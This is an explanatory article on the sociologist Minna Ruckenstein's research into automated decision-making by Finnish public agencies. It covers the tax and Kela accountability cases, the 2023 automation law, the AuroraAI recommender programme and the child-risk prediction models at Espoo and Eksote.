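# Minna Ruckenstein on public-sector algorithms and AI governance in Finland

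## Who is Minna Ruckenstein, and why does she start from people's experience of algorithms?

Minna Ruckenstein is a social scientist at the University of Helsinki who studies how people live with software that sorts, ranks and makes decisions about them. She is professor of Emerging Technologies in Society at the university's Consumer Society Research Centre, where she directs the Datafied Life Collaboratory research group. *Minna Ruckenstein*, a profile by the Geneva science and diplomacy foundation GESDA, lists the anthropology of technology, media research and consumer economics among her disciplines. Her cases include advertising, insurance and social work.

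Ruckenstein's writing on public authorities deals with automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people. The software may follow fixed rules, as when a program checks an applicant's income against a limit, or it may use machine learning, which derives its rules from past data. She usually speaks of algorithmic systems, which she defines, following the anthropologist Nick Seaver, as "dynamic arrangements of people and code". By that definition, the official who types in the application and the manager who set the income limit are as much a part of the system as the program is. Malmö University's *Re-humanising Automated Decision-Making*, the page of a research network to which Ruckenstein belonged, argues that humans take part at every stage of ADM, although many people understand it as decision-making without humans.

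That network, which Martin Berg of Malmö University led from 2019 to 2023, is one of several overlapping projects behind her public-sector work. In the same years she headed Algorithmic Culture, which the Kone Foundation funded. Most of it concerned online life, but the journalist Johanna Vehkoo, who interviewed her for the foundation, mentions that the team also studied Algot, a Swedish system that decides on social benefits (Vehkoo (2022), in *Different Routes*, outlines the project). REIMAGINE ADM followed from September 2022 to September 2025, with partner universities in Denmark, Slovenia, Belgium and Sweden. Its researchers watched what people do when they build, promote and evaluate automated systems, and asked which public values they act on. ERA-LEARN's *Reimagining public values in algorithmic futures* also explains the word "collaboratory", which joins "laboratory" and "collaboration"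 because the researchers wanted to experiment together with outsiders, including Finland's Digital and Population Data Services Agency.

The largest grant went to REPAIR, a consortium that studied what people learn about algorithmic systems when those systems break. The Research Council of Finland (2022) gave Ruckenstein's part €965,478 for the three years from October 2022. REPAIR's *Valuable breakages* explains that the project looks at the state because public authorities, which must do more with shrinking resources, are automating services without settled operating models or enough regulatory oversight. A smaller project, BROKERS (2025–2026), works out which of the lawyers, engineers, project managers and ethicists around a new system need to talk to each other, and how, according to Research.fi's *Brokering algorithmic futures (BROKERS)*.

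### The Finnish setting

Finland is a Nordic welfare state in which people trust public institutions more than people in most countries do. Kela, the Social Insurance Institution, handles around forty core benefits and pays out about €15.5 billion a year. Ruckenstein and Velkova (2019) point out in *Automating Society 2019* that most Finns, whatever their income, receive something from it during their lives. Kela has used conventional software to automate decisions for decades, so automation in Finnish administration long predates the current excitement about AI. Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar who worked in the REPAIR consortium, contrasts Finland with Estonia, which got rid of its Soviet-era statutes at independence and could legislate quickly for digital government. Finland has a constitutional tradition that goes back to Swedish rule. In the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration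 turns citizens into quality controllers*, Koulu suggests that this tradition may protect people, and hopes it can help to challenge the idea that everything must become digital.

The national push for AI began in May 2017 with the Artificial Intelligence Programme, which the minister of economic affairs commissioned. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the steering group. Its first report, that October, presented AI as a chance for Finland to be among the winners of an economic transformation. A small country had to concentrate its efforts, so the programme sought "a broad-based consensus" about what AI could do. It promised growth for companies and mainly efficiency for the public sector, above all in health care. Public services would also be available at any hour and in any language, digital assistants would replace queues and telephone appointments, and software would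 predict what each citizen would need. Ruckenstein and Julia Velkova, her co-author at Helsinki, noticed that the programme did not discuss automated decisions at all, although better and more personal service at lower cost could hardly be achieved without many of them.

This period led to a free online course on AI from the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor, for which close to a hundred thousand people had signed up by the time Ruckenstein and Velkova wrote. It also led to AuroraAI, which the government launched in 2020 and which Tupasela, in *Re-enchanted by AuroraAI*, describes as a kind of AI assistant for citizens. Finland also invested heavily in computing, and Interface's *Decoupling Infrastructure and Talent* (2026) counts it among Europe's leaders in AI infrastructure, though it has trouble attracting specialists. According to Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi (2020), in *Automating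 Society Report 2020*, technical and legal questions dominated the public debate in 2020 and ethics was gaining ground, but the societal perspective stayed marginal and somebody had to keep bringing it back into the discussion.

### The argument for re-humanizing

Ruckenstein argued for putting people back into stories about AI in *Time to re-humanize algorithmic systems*, a two-page opinion column published online in the journal *AI & Society* in 2022. The column starts from a book by the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who followed the matsutake mushroom around the world in order to move humans out of the leading role in stories about how worlds come to be. Ruckenstein thinks stories about AI need the opposite treatment, because people are already missing from them.

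Ruckenstein blames what the sociologist Malte Ziewitz named the "algorithmic drama", a way of talking in which algorithms are powerful characters and people are the ones things happen to. Scholars talk this way as much as journalists do. Nick Seaver's *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* quotes two of their quips, "slave to the algorithm" and "the algorithm is gonna get you". According to Ruckenstein, anticipation keeps the drama going, because speakers treat AI as inevitable and so have only the response to it left to discuss.

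The hopeful version points to machines that win at Go or diagnose rare diseases, and to convenient smart homes and cities. In the gloomy version, algorithms come from outside and take away people's free will. Ruckenstein's objection to the gloomy version is that once people feel they have lost their autonomy, they go into crisis mode, and nobody asks any longer whether the loss has happened, how, or in which situations. Both versions also leave out the people who are bringing the future about: those who design and market the systems, those who collect, clean and label the data, and the users who spend hours adjusting to a new tool and tinkering with it. The Finnish AI Programme fits her description rather well. Its first report described a pressure for rapid change to which the whole society had to respond, but the programme was itself one of the sources of that pressure.

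This is also why her group avoids the term "artificial intelligence". To Ruckenstein, it suggests a mechanical power that runs without people, and she is wary of crediting machines with intentions or decisions of their own. Avoiding the term also helps research on the public sector, though she does not mention this. A benefit system with fixed rules can wrong people just as a learning one can, and a researcher looking only for "AI" would miss it.

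She instead wants research on how people imagine, promote, use and resist these systems. Her examples include content moderators' ideas of a good division of labour between themselves and a machine, social workers who take up algorithmic decision aids, prisoners who train AI, and staff who supervise chatbots that seem to work alone. The column contains no data of its own, and she gives no count to support her judgement that such research was "surprisingly limited" in 2022.

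Part of the column has dated. Ruckenstein wrote that machines can sort and classify large datasets but cannot feel or make sense of life, and that algorithmic technologies grasp little of the contingencies of daily life. By late 2026, AI models were finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more and had solved famous open problems in mathematics, so "sort and classify" no longer describes what they can do. Whether any of them feels anything is a separate question. The column also challenges the idea that machines "could or should ever work autonomously", and her doubt that they could has aged much worse than her doubt that they should. Her main point still holds, since people decide where a model is used, which decisions it may make, and who answers complaints.

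### When "human-centric" means fitting people to the system

Putting humans at the centre doesn't guarantee anything either, and Ruckenstein had done fieldwork on this with the MyData movement. MyData began in Finland and wants individuals, not the organisations that collect the data, to decide what happens to personal data about purchases, health or location. In its 2015 white paper, the movement called this a "human-centric" system. In *The social imaginaries of data activism* (2019), Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein describe working alongside the activists from 2014 to 2018. They took part in three research projects, joined a Facebook group of 450 members and helped at the annual conferences in Helsinki. At the first joint meetings, they were shown many slides of databases and data flows, and felt that their questions about society were beside the point.

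Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein interpret the MyData movement through the political theorist Langdon Winner's concept of "reverse adaptation", in which people adapt to a technical system when the system should adapt to them. MyData's developers wanted to undo this, but their remedy was more infrastructure, more data in circulation and, in some proposals, a market where people could sell their own data. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein asked whether this might strengthen the system it was meant to control. In such a market, the well-off could afford privacy, while poorer people traded their data for basic services. In 2017 the two researchers co-hosted a conference track called "Our Data" to argue for collective control.

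Three years later, Ruckenstein stated the result more firmly in the re-humanizing column. She wrote that "human-centric" arrangements often turn into development aims that tie people efficiently into human–technology loops and expect them to fit processes that somebody else has prescribed. The 2019 article is more tentative because the infrastructure was still unfinished, so the fieldwork could document how developers pictured the user but not how users fared. The warning applies well beyond the movement itself, since Finnish officials took up its vocabulary too. In 2018, a Ministry of Finance group drafting an ethical information policy discussed people's rights to their data under the name MyData.

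### Stories as evidence

*The Feel of Algorithms*, Ruckenstein's 2023 book, gives the fullest reason for starting from experience. Early in the book, she describes Maisa, a fifty-year-old practical nurse who posted on Facebook when one of her children broke an ankle, and again when her second child did too. That same day, an insurance salesperson rang to offer extra accident cover, "because an ankle may break". Maisa wondered whether the company had been reading her posts. Ruckenstein immediately cautions that the story may not be accurate, and that Finnish insurers may not use Facebook posts for personalised marketing.

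Companies guard their most influential algorithms as trade secrets, and even the professionals who work with them every day have only partial information. Ruckenstein argues in *The Feel of Algorithms* that people therefore get to know algorithms by feeling what they do and telling stories about it. Even when a story is wrong about the software, it is good evidence of the person's situation, including what they can find out, whom they suspect, and what they will do next. One example is the belief that Facebook listens in through the phone's microphone. Ruckenstein told Vehkoo that this belief has become an "affective fact", one that feels true without proof and grows stronger with each denial.

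Vehkoo's article describes a case where such a story was useful. In May 2021 a rumour spread that the tabloid *Iltalehti* was deleting readers' comments in favour of the Finns Party. The newspaper had outsourced moderation to a company whose founder and chairman was a Finns Party member of parliament. *Iltalehti* investigated and found no sign of bias in the software; when comments had been wrongly removed, human moderators had usually made the mistake. So the rumour was wrong, as far as an internal review can establish. But it drew attention to a real fact about who ran the system, and it prompted the editors to explain how moderation worked and show many complainants whether a person or the machine had removed their comment.

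Ruckenstein uses her interviews to identify "structures of feeling", the critic Raymond Williams's term for emotions that people share because they live under the same conditions. The most common is pleasure in convenience. Another is fear of hacking, surveillance or where the technology is heading. Irritation interests her most, because irritated people have to say what is wrong, and so describe the mismatch between themselves and the machine. Ruckenstein and Granroth (2020) had already found in *Algorithms, advertising and the intimacy of surveillance* that people can want incompatible things, objecting to advertising that tracks them while also wanting it to anticipate their needs better.

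*Technological Imaginaries and Technological Determinism* (Granroth 2020) describes interviews that Julia Granroth, the co-author of that article, carried out for a project Ruckenstein led. In the summer of 2017 she interviewed 25 people in Helsinki with ordinary technical knowledge. She found the first few through her Facebook contacts, and they led her to others. The interviewees were aged 19 to 56, mostly 25 to 30, and included a chef, a practical nurse, students and unemployed people. She asked where they noticed algorithms, how they reacted and whether they tried to influence them. In 2018 she added nine digital marketers and went back to five of the first group who knew something about marketing. These interviews very probably overlap with the book's, which also include a practical nurse and marketers.

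The book is mostly about commercial platforms. The people in it talk about Facebook, Google and Amazon's voice assistant, and hardly mention Kela or the tax office. Feher (2024) reviewed the book warmly but thought it gave Facebook too much space. This focus matters when applying the findings to the state, because people who need a housing allowance can apply only to Kela, whereas an annoyed Spotify listener can cancel the subscription.

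Anecdotes cannot show how a system works or how common a harm is. Ruckenstein largely grants the first point, since she makes no claim that Maisa was right about the insurer. Her reply to the second, as the publisher's description of *The Feel of Algorithms* puts it, is that the emotional reactions are "not simply individual responses" and "tell a more generalizable story". But this reply only supports generalising about a pattern of feeling. A few dozen conversations can establish that a kind of irritation exists and what sets it off, but not whether it affects one Finn in ten or one in two. A sample that grew out of a young researcher's circle in the capital is a weak basis even for listing the kinds of irritation. Feher objects that the book mainly reflects a professional elite. That seems a little unfair, since the interviewees include a chef and a nurse, but Granroth's interviews leave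 out pensioners and people who avoid computers, who may have the most trouble with a digital benefit office. Ruckenstein has also used other material on Finnish authorities. The chapters she co-wrote for the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch draw on ombudsman's letters, a tribunal decision and the agencies' own plans.

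## When Finnish agencies automated decisions, who was accountable?

Ruckenstein's most detailed work on Finnish authorities is in two editions of *Automating Society*, AlgorithmWatch's country-by-country report on automated decision-making in Europe. She wrote the 2019 chapter on Finland with Julia Velkova and the 2020 chapter with Tuukka Lehtiniemi. Both chapters catalogue systems that had already come to public notice, usually because somebody had complained about them or a company had advertised them, so the cases are not a representative sample of Finnish automation.

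Some of the cases involve private companies. Ruckenstein and Velkova describe a man in his thirties from the countryside who wanted credit to buy building materials online. The credit company, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down and at first told him it didn't have to give reasons. It had scored him by his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence without looking at his income. In 2018 the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal banned the practice, noting that a woman or a Swedish speaker in his position would have got the loan.

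What companies say about themselves can be unreliable. The 2019 chapter reported that Digital Minds, a start-up that assessed job applicants from their emails and social media, had between 10 and 20 corporate clients. A year later, Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi cited the national broadcaster's report that fewer than ten jobseekers had agreed to the social media analysis and one to the email analysis, and that no employer had used either to recruit anyone. They concluded that the details of automated decision-making (ADM) systems matter most and are laborious to uncover. They had better evidence on public agencies, because official overseers could demand answers. This evidence showed that agencies short of money had automated decisions before dealing with the legal questions. Finland had also yet to hold the societal debate that Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi called overdue.

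### A mistaken tax assessment

The tax case began when Maija Sakslin, a deputy to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, received two complaints about errors in automated assessments. Parliament appoints the Ombudsman to check that authorities obey the law. In one case, the Tax Administration's software found contradictory information about the type of tax a person owed and sent automatic requests for clarification. When these did not resolve the contradiction, the system issued an assessment with a 20 per cent increase and a late-payment charge, although the taxpayer had already paid the tax. The Tax Administration withdrew the charge after the taxpayer asked for a correction.

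People who received such letters had trouble finding anyone to ask. According to Ruckenstein and Velkova, the letters gave only general service numbers, and the system produced no reasons for its decisions. Taxpayers who called reached an official who had taken no part in the decision and lacked the detailed information needed to explain it. The Tax Administration had named a "process owner" for each automated process, an official who was formally responsible for every decision the process produced but had not made those decisions.

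Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi report that the Tax Administration's systems handled hundreds of thousands of matters a year from start to finish. The systems sent reminders and monitored payments, but they also imposed additional taxes. The agency said that more than 80 per cent of tax decisions were fully automated, and that it would need over 2,000 new employees if automation were banned. It was defending its own practice when it gave these figures, but even half that many new staff would be a large expense, and many of the decisions presumably involved sums that nobody disputed. The Ombudsman's office itself (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, 2020) pointed out in a reply to a government consultation that shoppers have long let machines determine such things as the refund on an empty bottle.

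In November 2019 Sakslin found the procedures unlawful. The Tax Administration had relied on general legislation that did not deal with automated decisions, but the constitution required an unambiguous statute specifying, among other things, which matters software may decide. The legislation also did not define an algorithm, and the public could not scrutinise the algorithms in use without such a definition. Sakslin also rejected the reliance on process owners, because it made accountability indirect and left it unclear which official was personally answerable under constitutional and criminal law. She held that good governance entitles taxpayers to know when a system has decided their case automatically, and on what basis.

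Her point about personal accountability is especially important in Finland because of section 118 of the constitution. Under it, a person whose rights an official has violated through an unlawful act or omission can seek that official's punishment and claim damages. Both remedies depend on there being an official who acted or failed to act. Sakslin urged the authorities to work out quickly what legislation they needed. She did not tell the Tax Administration to switch its systems off, and she had no power to change its decisions. Commenting on a draft tax law three years later, Sakslin (2022) recalled that she had found it regrettable that the agency had introduced automation so widely without a proper inquiry.

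### Kela's rules and the Chancellor's questions

At Kela, the difficulty started with the law the software had to apply. Ruckenstein and Velkova counted more than 200 pieces of regulation from six ministries, accumulated over 30 years. These regulations contained more than 20 interpretations of "income", so a programmer could not define the word just once. Benefits also affect one another, so a system that advises applicants on which to claim needs a rule for choosing the best combination. Somebody has to decide whether "best" means the most money for the applicant or some other political or economic goal.

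Ruckenstein and Velkova expected Kela to train machine learning models on its past decisions. They also asked how it would explain a decision tree to customers in words they could follow, or tell them that an outcome was only probably right. New benefits would have no past decisions to learn from, so Kela would need staff to create substitute data, and others to check the models' decisions. Kela now states on its website, however, that it does not use rules based on machine learning or statistical modelling to make automated decisions. It therefore doesn't have to explain probabilities, but the conflicting definitions of income are just as much a problem for fixed rules.

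In 2018 somebody complained to the Chancellor of Justice, who supervises the legality of authorities' actions, about an unemployment benefit decision by Kela. Kela had made tens of thousands of such decisions automatically and, like the Tax Administration, had not named anyone who could give further information, although the law then required it. In autumn 2019 the Chancellor opened a wider inquiry on his own initiative. As Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi recount, he noted that Kela publicly claimed a right to automate decisions but did not disclose which ones it automated, or whether it automated them fully or partly. He wanted to know the legal basis, how customers could learn what rules the software followed, and how responsibility was divided among managers, developers and the officials who handle benefits.

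The Chancellor summarised the replies in Oikeuskanslerinvirasto's *Arviomuistio hallinnon automaattiseen päätöksentekoon liittyvistä yleislainsäädännön sääntelytarpeista* (2020), his response to the consultation on a general law. Kela and the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health considered automated decisions very important in a digitalising society. Kela thought the inadequate law was the biggest problem because the uncertainty was holding up its development projects. The Chancellor largely agreed that a law was urgent. Without one, some agencies had to hold back from otherwise justified automation, while others were already using it widely on unclear legal grounds. He added that automation at its best can give people prompt and error-free service.

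### Why the last official matters

Migri, the Finnish Immigration Service, was at an earlier stage. It made about 104,000 decisions in 2019, and Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi acknowledge that long waits caused applicants anguish. Chatbots introduced in 2018 had already helped Migri answer around 80 per cent of telephone calls, up from around 20 per cent, because many callers had routine questions. Migri proposed that software carry out the whole decision process only for straightforward cases that ended in the applicant's favour. Officials would handle refusals and anything that needed individual consideration, including asylum claims, although software could take over some of the steps.

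Migri decided about 71,000 residence permit applications that year and approved 87 per cent of them. The limit would therefore have allowed full automation of up to about 62,000 decisions, although not all of them can have been straightforward. In 2019 Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee criticised the bill that would have allowed full automation. It doubted that the bill secured good governance and officials' responsibility for their actions, and it preferred one general law to separate rules for each agency.

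Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi argue that full automation is a different kind of process from automating part of the work, although agencies often present automation as gradual and Kela did automate gradually. As the tax case helps to show, an official who approves each decision can hear the person concerned, notice that the tax has been paid and answer for a mistake, however much of the preparation software does. Once no official is involved, the duties of good governance still apply, but nobody performs them in the individual case, and the law has to assign them to someone else.

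The distinction between fully automated decisions and those an official approves is sound as an account of legal responsibility, but it is a poor measure of how much human thought went into a decision. An official who approves one prepared draft after another may add very little judgement, while the people who write the rules of a fully automated system exercise a good deal of it. Ruckenstein's definition of algorithmic systems, which includes the people, is consistent with this.

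### What the law has allowed since 2023

Parliament chose a general law, which took effect on 1 May 2023 and consists mainly of two amending acts. *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (Finlex, 2023) adds a chapter to the Administrative Procedure Act on decisions that no human reviews and approves. The law therefore draws the boundary that Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi had stressed. An authority may automate such a decision if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do. The software must follow rules that people have written in advance, which excludes machine learning. The person concerned must be able to ask for a free review by a human, unless the authority simply grants a request that affects nobody else.

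The law is more permissive than Migri's plan because it lets authorities automate refusals as long as people can have them reviewed. Kela automatically cancels certain benefits when a customer does not answer a request for information.

The other act, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), covers responsibility. Before an authority starts using a system, it must publish on its website a formal deployment decision that states the legal grounds and who made the decision. It must document how the rules prevent discrimination and how the system provides for hearing the parties and giving reasons. It must also name who checks that this documentation is lawful, who is responsible for quality before launch, and who handles errors afterwards. For at least five years, it must be able to show which rules were used to decide a given case. Employees who do this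 work are liable under the criminal law on officials, although they cannot lose their post as a penalty.

In a master's thesis at the University of Lapland, Riku Siivonen explains that the law attaches liability to the work of introducing and maintaining the system because an official cannot influence the outcome of a single automated decision. This resembles the process-owner arrangement that Sakslin rejected, since responsibility still attaches to the system and not the individual decision. But Parliament has now authorised the arrangement, divided it into specific duties and made a key document public. This fully answers her objection about the legal basis and partly answers her objection about accountability.

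In the Finnish chapter of a 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers, the legal scholars Sofia Heikkonen, Ida Koivisto and Riikka Koulu doubt that someone can always be held responsible under the arrangement. Several people's work may contribute to a fault, and Finnish law recognises neither joint liability among officials nor the liability of an authority as a whole for this purpose. This matters more for punishment than for compensation, because the state must pay for damage in some situations even when nobody can identify the individual who caused it, as the Chancellor observed in Oikeuskanslerinvirasto's consultation reply.

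### The same letter under the new law

A taxpayer who received a mistaken assessment today would learn from it that software had made the decision and where to find the deployment decision, both of which Sakslin had asked for. But the letter still would not have to name anyone to call. Ordinary administrative decisions must name a person who can provide further information. Kela had acted unlawfully by omitting this name, but Finlex shows that the 2023 law exempts automated decisions from the requirement.

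Contact details came up again in 2025, when the Finnish Government was preparing *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laeiksi Kansaneläkelaitoksesta annetun lain, valtiontalouden tarkastusvirastosta annetun lain*, a bill to amend the act on Kela and two other acts. The draft contained new rules on how Kela notifies people of decisions and gives contact details. According to a critical legal comment from May 2025, the drafters had not assessed these rules against the constitutional right to legal protection.

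The taxpayer might not reach a human by asking for a review either. A separate law on tax and customs, in force since January 2024, lets the Tax Administration decide some requests for correction automatically, although the general law forbids this. EU data protection law still entitles people to human intervention. The report for the Nordic Council of Ministers notes that the tax and customs law allows more automation but passed with 27 expert opinions, compared with more than 60 for the general law.

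Supervision is also fairly weak. Each authority decides for itself whether a type of case needs individual consideration, and that decision is a matter of judgement. The Information Management Board can look into the decision, but does so only when it sees a need, and it has very limited powers to issue binding orders. Drafters removed some of the powers they had planned to give it.

The new rules don't cover systems that stop short of full automation. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), software also prepares draft decisions that an official checks and finalises, and PRH says these are not automated decisions under the act. The risk predictions that Espoo and the Eksote district tried out in social care, or AuroraAI's recommendations, would not count either unless software used them to decide a case. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi wanted ADM to be understood together with the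 organisation around it, but the law covers only the last step.

### Citizens in the drafting

Koulu and the sociologist Terhi Esko found independent evidence of the missing debate when they read all the statements that organisations and experts submitted during the drafting of the general law. Ruckenstein was not an author of the study, though she and Koulu both worked in REPAIR. According to the University of Helsinki, the study found that citizens' views were "conspicuously absent". The organisations and experts mostly discussed good governance and the benefits authorities saw in automation, and did not really expect citizens to understand the technology. Koulu and Esko concluded that the process served to keep existing systems running.

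Kela's answer to a survey on the draft supports them. Asked whether the proposal covered Kela's current automated processes, Lemettinen (2022) replied in *APT vaikutustenarviointi* that it mostly covered the agency's rule-based automation and that he saw no significant need to change the legislation for its sector. A law that started from the position of benefit applicants would probably have caused Kela more trouble. But the law was partly meant to let the agencies continue, since the overseers had asked for a legal basis and had not asked them to stop.

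The overseers did speak up for citizens, so "absent" needs some qualification too. In his reply to the consultation, the Chancellor complained that mass decisions often contain stiff, formulaic language and paragraphs irrelevant to the recipient's case. He wrote that people who cannot follow the reasons for a decision cannot easily judge whether it is right or appeal against it, especially if their ability to deal with authorities is already reduced. The final law requires good language in automated documents. But the statements lacked citizens' own accounts of such decisions, the kind of evidence Ruckenstein collects.

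Koulu and Esko also found that citizens, whom the drafters had overlooked, become quality controllers once a system is running, because authorities learn of many errors only when people complain. Esko asks how people can know when to complain if they do not understand how the decision was made. People also tend to trust computers, which may make them slower to challenge a tax decision made by an algorithm. Someone who loses a benefit for failing to answer Kela's letter is unlikely to write back and ask for a review. The agencies' best reply is that automation frees staff to help such people, and Kela says it can spend the time it saves on advice and support.

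## What did she question in AuroraAI and in risk prediction, and what became of them?

The Ministry of Finance wanted AuroraAI to tell people which services they needed, if possible before they asked. Software would combine data that different authorities held about a person to detect a "life event", such as retirement, the loss of a job or a student's move to a new city. It would then suggest suitable public and private services.

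A slide from October 2020, which Tupasela reproduces, shows the process in more detail. Analysts would use surveys and other data to sort people going through the same life event into "well-being clusters". An algorithm would match the clusters with services from providers in the network. Users would answer a questionnaire called "How am I doing?", receive recommendations and comment on them, and machine learning would use the comments to improve later recommendations. Leikas, Johri, Latvanen and colleagues (2022), in *Governing Ethical AI Transformation*, compare this to a streaming platform, which combines a user's history with that of people classed as similar. They also describe DigiMe, a digital profile covering eight aspects of a person's life, including health, income, education and social connections. The eight aspects came from a 2009 report by the economist Joseph Stiglitz and others,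 which proposed them as measures of how whole societies were doing.

The plan was much smaller at first. In the national AI programme's 2017 report, Aurora was a citizen's assistant similar to Apple's Siri. By 2019 the ministry was calling AuroraAI "a concept for human-centric and ethical society in the age of artificial intelligence". Its promoters spoke of "a nanny" and "a good guardian", and the publicity invited Finns to let their digital twin empower them. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi found that AuroraAI had become vaguer and its aims broader, although the plans still described something like a recommender system for public services. In the ministry's development plan for 2019–2023, *AuroraAI* (2019), the chapter headed "What is AuroraAI about?" begins on page 16, after chapters on human-centricity, trust and the empowerment of citizens. Tupasela, a sociologist who sat on the programme's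 ethics board, reports that one of the main consulting companies withdrew because it was unclear what it was supposed to produce.

AuroraAI's promoters wanted to solve a real problem. Finland's population is ageing, and people with complicated lives go from one public service to another. For *Trust in Public Sector AI* (2024), Dan, Kalliokoski and Shahzad interviewed people involved in the programme or familiar with it in 2020 and 2021. One interviewee complained that health and social care organisations held enormous amounts of data and had no smart way to use it. The interviewees hoped that AuroraAI would save money by helping people before their troubles became expensive.

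### Divorce services on statistical grounds

Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi didn't expect many Finns to object to the idea of timely public services. They asked what would happen if the recommendations worked, and used divorce as their example. The plans counted changes in family relations among the life events. The system could therefore offer a couple divorce-related services as soon as the data showed that they statistically resembled couples who had separated. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi thought people would probably disapprove of this. A wrong guess would be insulting, and a right one could be worse if only one spouse had been thinking about divorce. Somebody would have to decide which services the system should not offer, and Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi asked on what legal or moral grounds.

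They also doubted the promise that AuroraAI would give people control over their decisions. Choosing which suggestions to show or leave out, and when to show them, influences what people do, a practice usually called "nudging". AuroraAI would therefore affect which benefits people applied for and which health services they used, even though nobody had to follow its advice.

Recommendations that work change how much people use services, and so what the state spends. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi also asked whether AuroraAI would maximise the use of services, minimise costs or improve well-being, and who would choose. The promoters tended to talk as if these goals went together, and with preventive care they may. But they conflict when someone has never claimed a benefit she is entitled to. Telling her about it would raise the state's costs and, most likely, her well-being, so a system built to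 save money would not tell her.

Savings were uncertain in any case. Dan and colleagues point out that a small part of the population accounts for most health and social care spending in Finland. Sharing data with AuroraAI was to be voluntary, and people who were already doing well might be the most willing to share it. In that case, the system would give its best advice to the people whose care cost the state least.

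### Lists of risk factors

Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi considered AuroraAI closely related to the models that some local authorities had built to predict social problems. Both depended on combining records from different parts of the administration, though AuroraAI would recommend services when it detected a need, while the models would warn of a risk.

The city of Espoo and the software company Tieto ran the first such experiment in Finland in 2017 and 2018. They analysed anonymised health care, social care and early education data from 2002 to 2016, covering 520,000 people and 37 million client contacts. Ruckenstein and Velkova report that the analysis found about 280 factors that could predict a need for child welfare services. It also let the city follow whole families through its services, which its own data systems could not usually do. Tieto learned enough from the work to develop a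 commercial AI platform, which Ruckenstein and Velkova thought raised further ethical questions.

Eksote, the social and health care district of South Karelia, went further in 2018 with the Finnish firm Avaintec. It first defined the outcomes it wanted to prevent, including poor school grades, frequent absence, psychiatric care, substance abuse and being taken into custody. The model then searched the records of maternity clinics, kindergartens, schools, health care and social services for factors that tended to precede those outcomes. It found 1,340 risk factors, including a child's bad teeth, parents' missed appointments at the maternity clinic and a sibling who bullied others at school.

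In 2019 Eksote began a similar project on the social exclusion of young adults with the Japanese company Fujitsu, which announced that its model identified some 90 per cent of those at risk. This figure means little without the number of false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 young adults are heading for exclusion and the model finds 45 of them. If it also flags one in five of the others, it flags 235 people in total, and fewer than one in five of those are heading for exclusion. Eksote also could not use the model to identify individuals, because it worked on pseudonymised data and produced a general list of risk factors. The 90 per cent therefore presumably describes how well the model sorted old records.

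Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi thought such lists added little to traditional statistical research, and even less to the intuition of experienced social workers. A social worker already knows that a child with neglected hygiene or a string of missed appointments may or may not have problems later. Their view of the lists as they stood seems right to me, though nobody had compared the models with social workers' judgement.

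Eksote's developers hoped to go beyond a list and have the information systems raise an alarm when a particular child's risk factors passed a threshold. Finnish law let researchers combine data from different branches of administration if it did not identify anyone, but it did not let authorities continuously combine data on identifiable people. Eksote therefore treated the 2018 project as a trial, and further steps would have to wait for changes in the law. For the young adults, it was looking into whether staff could ask clients for consent at an appointment and then run the model on their data. Espoo had also tested the technical side of an alert system, but said it needed ethical guidance before introducing one.

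The legal limit made the models fairly harmless but fairly useless. If Parliament had lifted it, the complaint that the models added little would have been much weaker, and another of Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi's objections would have mattered more. They warned that these projects tend to treat risk as a property of the individual, which could have punitive results once officials learn of it. For example, a family that misses appointments because the clinic is far away would be classed as risky.

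### Ethics by challenge and by committee

Finland addressed the ethics of AI in these years, at least on paper. In October 2018 the national AI programme launched an ethics challenge aimed at self-regulation, which asked companies to share the principles by which they used AI. It asked them, for example, whether their training data was biased and who was responsible for an AI's decisions. The retailer K Group, the bank OP and the forestry company Stora Enso were among the first to join, and more than fifty companies were taking part when Ruckenstein and Velkova wrote.

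Early in 2019 the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) offered the AuroraAI project "ethical sparring" from its own experts. FCAI wrote in *Aurora AI plans to revolutionize public services* that ethical concerns had to be evaluated "at the get-go, not as an afterthought". The programme did not set up its Ethics Board until autumn 2020, two years after the official start and three years after civil servants had begun working on the concept.

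Fifteen organisations sat on the board, including two universities, ministries, NGOs, the Lutheran Church and the associations of municipalities and technology companies. It held six themed meetings in 2020 and 2021 and wrote two reports for the programme's leaders. Leikas and colleagues, some of whom worked for the ministry or the digital agency building AuroraAI, report that the board liked much of the programme. Its members thought it worthwhile to help people find services when there was too much information. They warmly approved of joining up services around stressful life events, and they commended the use of data to understand how different groups were faring, provided that privacy was examined closely. Leikas and colleagues also valued the board as a place where people from different fields learned from one another.

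The same article openly describes the board's worries, several of which make Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi's questions more concrete. Young people were a priority group, and mental health services for them already had queues of weeks or months. If the threshold for a recommendation was too low, a state-owned AI would send teenagers with ordinary troubles into the same queues. Anonymity had also become doubtful. Users were originally meant to be anonymous, but a system that learns needs data on how people fared after taking its advice, so the developers added user profiles and then an account.

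The programme had not involved ordinary citizens in the design, except through the NGOs on the board. It argued that its grander ideas might take a couple of decades to realise, so it made no sense to bring them to the public yet. Leikas and colleagues find this defensible but reply that those ideas were the very reason for the current work. They also doubt that a board appointed so late could affect the programme's goals, and they mention openly voiced suspicions of "ethics washing", or talking about ethics for show.

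Some plans did change. Tupasela describes a proposal for AuroraAI to guide people towards life goals, such as finishing school or losing weight, with game-like features to get them "hooked" and rewards when they succeeded. The developers dropped the rewards once they understood that the government would be defining a good life. They then considered letting people set their own goals, but dropped that too because someone would still have to decide whether a goal such as drinking beer on a beach was acceptable. Tupasela does not say how much the board influenced these decisions.

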